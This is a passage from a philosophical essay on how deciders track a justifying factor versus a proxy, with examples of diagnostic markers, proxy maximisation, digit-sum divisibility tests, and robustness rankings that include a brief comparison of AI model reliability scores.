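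Suppose that happiness and beauty had always been equal in this example, so that people had seen only states like (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The proxy would have seemed excellent, because it would have ranked all of these correctly. If the decider could move only between such states, maximising *x* would even take it to the best state of all, with 3.32 of each. The proxy fails because the decider can raise one without the other. A weaker decider that started at (3, 3) and could only use spare resources would stop at 3.58 and do only good. So a proxy that is harmless for a weak decider can be harmful for a more powerful one, because the more powerful one can reach more states.

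The blood marker is not part of what makes a patient well, whereas the proxy in Neth's example, happiness, is part of what matters. But Neth shows that the model also covers proxies that merely correlate with what matters. Suppose only *x* is valuable and the proxy is *y*. Under the same limits, maximising *y* from (3, 3) reduces true value from 3 to 0, however closely *x* and *y* were correlated before.

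This partly answers the sceptic who asked who chooses the range. The states a decider can reach are a matter of fact, given where it starts and what it can do, and leaving some of them out would need a special reason. But the range also includes situations the decider can't bring about, such as the arrival of a virus from elsewhere. A program that only files diagnoses may have almost no effect on the situations it meets, so its R has to come from its surroundings and the needs of the people who use it.

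### What survives

If we have stated the range R and given reasons for it, we can still distinguish the two doctors with identical records, as long as R includes situations where they hear about the virus and can order a DNA test. The distinction is relative to a range, but for any given range it is a matter of fact, just as it is a matter of fact whether a car can climb a given hill.

We can also rank some deciders by their coverage, meaning all the situations in which their verdicts agree with infection at the required rate. Since the definition applies to each situation separately, a decider tracks infection over R exactly when its coverage includes all of R. One decider is at least as robust as another if its coverage includes everything the other's does. Within the three nested ranges, the two-test system ranks above the marker-reader.

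The ranking is only partial, because sometimes neither coverage includes the other. A doctor who relies on the DNA test alone judges infection correctly during the viral outbreak, when the marker-reader fails. But if a batch of DNA kits were contaminated, she would fail and the marker-reader would not. We can't say which of them tracks infection better overall without deciding how much each situation matters, and that again depends on what people need the doctors for.

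We can use coverage to compare two facts as well as two deciders. The marker-reader has wider coverage for the marker than for infection, so we can reasonably say that it follows the marker rather than infection. The reverse is true of the two-test system. But we can draw this contrast only between particular pairs of facts, not between a factor and all its possible rivals, which include the combined test result.

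The distinction also still leads to different predictions. If we say that a doctor tracks infection over a range that includes hospitals she has never visited, we are predicting her verdicts there, and we may be wrong. Kelly and colleagues' results show how much can depend on such predictions. They compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success was enough, but between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to be right every time. Someone who saw only the first scores would have had almost no reason to prefer one model to another, and might have chosen one that fails four families in five.

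The line between a justifying factor and its proxy does not depend on which range we choose or what deciders respond to. Antibiotics help by killing bacteria, whatever doctors respond to. The reduction relies on this line, since we cannot measure a decider's agreement with the justifying factor until we know which fact that is. Similarly, we could not have learned from the maximiser's behaviour in Neth's example that it had lost something. We knew only because the example specified that beauty was valuable.

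### What does not survive

On the reduction, an inner state tracks infection or fails to track it only relative to a range. Take the state that the doctor who reads the marker enters on seeing a positive result. This state had the same causes and effects on Monday, when the virus reached the town, as it had on Sunday. But if R contains whatever could easily have happened, the doctor tracked infection over R on Sunday and not on Monday. An event across town can't remove a property that an inner state has by itself, so tracking infection isn't such a property.

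One could object that the doctor's dispositions were the same all along, since the virus would have misled the doctor on Sunday too. That is true, and it means that the doctor's coverage did not change. But coverage is not a yes-or-no property. A rope may be able to hold 200 kilograms regardless of what anyone hangs from it, but whether it is strong enough depends on the load. Coverage is like the rope's breaking point, while "tracks infection" with no range is like "strong enough" with no load. (Even the coverage depends on what we count as part of the decider, as the doctor with a guardian showed.)

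The reduction by itself gives no reason to single out one range for every purpose. Fixing one range might restore the yes-or-no property, but we would need to explain why that range is special. We could choose the situations that shaped the state during evolution or training, on the grounds that this history gives the state its function. Or we could choose the situations in which the decider learns that its proxy has become unreliable, on the grounds that a decider must treat its proxy as evidence. Each of these explanations relies on one of the other answers.

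This matters if we expect tracking to behave like knowledge. In *The Pragmatic Dimension of Knowledge*, Dretske observes that knowing that something is so, unlike being wealthy, is not a matter of degree. One of two wealthy people can be wealthier, but if two doctors both know that a patient has an infection, it is odd to say that one of them knows it more. On the reduction, tracking is closer to wealth. One decider can track infection over a wider range than another, or with fewer mistakes. Whether a decider counts as tracking at all can also depend on the tolerance. If we allowed 40% of verdicts to be wrong, the marker-reader would count as tracking infection at both hospitals. Someone who accepts the reduction can still talk about "genuine" tracking, but only as shorthand for tracking over the range and within the tolerance that the speaker has in mind.

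### When nothing can separate the factor from the proxy

A factor and its proxy may be mathematically impossible to separate. Suppose two caretakers each need to know whether some chairs can be arranged in nine equal rows. One divides the number of chairs by nine. The other adds the number's digits and checks whether the sum is a multiple of nine. If neither makes a mistake, they will always get the same answer, because a whole number is a multiple of nine exactly when the sum of its decimal digits is. For example, the digits of 4,608 add up to 18, and 4,608 is 9 × 512.

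As with the triangles, no decider can track one of these facts without the other, whatever range and tolerance we choose. More generally, if F and P differ in at most a share *d* of the cases in each situation, a decider's rates of agreement with them can differ by at most *d*. The difference between tracking F and tracking P therefore shrinks as *d* does, and disappears when *d* is 0. The possible loss from relying on a proxy disappears in the same way. If a proxy score always equals true value, *e* is 0, so maximising the score loses nothing.

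We have to be careful about which fact a decider is using, though. Suppose somebody writes the number of chairs in base eight, where eighteen is "22", and both caretakers know this. The one who divides works out that there are eighteen chairs and that they will fit. The other adds the digits, gets 4, and wrongly says they will not. The proxy in the theorem has not failed, because the sum of eighteen's *decimal* digits is still 9. But this caretaker was relying on the digits on the page, which can change while the factor stays the same.

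Other pairs seem inseparable because of the laws of nature. A beam balance compares how strongly gravity pulls on two loads, whereas an engineer designing brakes needs to know how hard each load is to stop. Experiments have found no case where the heavier load is easier to stop, although there could be such cases in a world with different laws. We could not reach that world by any action, and the engineer has no reason to prepare for it. Over any range that matters to her, a device that tracks one property also tracks the other. A philosopher whose range included worlds with different laws could still distinguish the two properties.

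It is less clear whether there is still a line between the two facts when no possible case separates them. For infection and the marker, we could hold one fixed and ask whether the other still made a difference. We can't do this for the chairs, since a number is a multiple of nine if and only if its digit sum is. But we can still ask which fact explains the other. The chairs fill nine equal rows because their number is nine times some whole number. The digits indicate this only because ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by nine, and the rows would be equal even if nobody had ever written numbers in base ten. If two facts can differ in what they explain even when no possible case separates them, then being a multiple of nine is still the justifying factor and the digit sum is still only a proxy, even though no decider could track one without the other. Someone who rejects such differences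 would have to say that the two are equally good candidates for what justifies the caretaker's decision.
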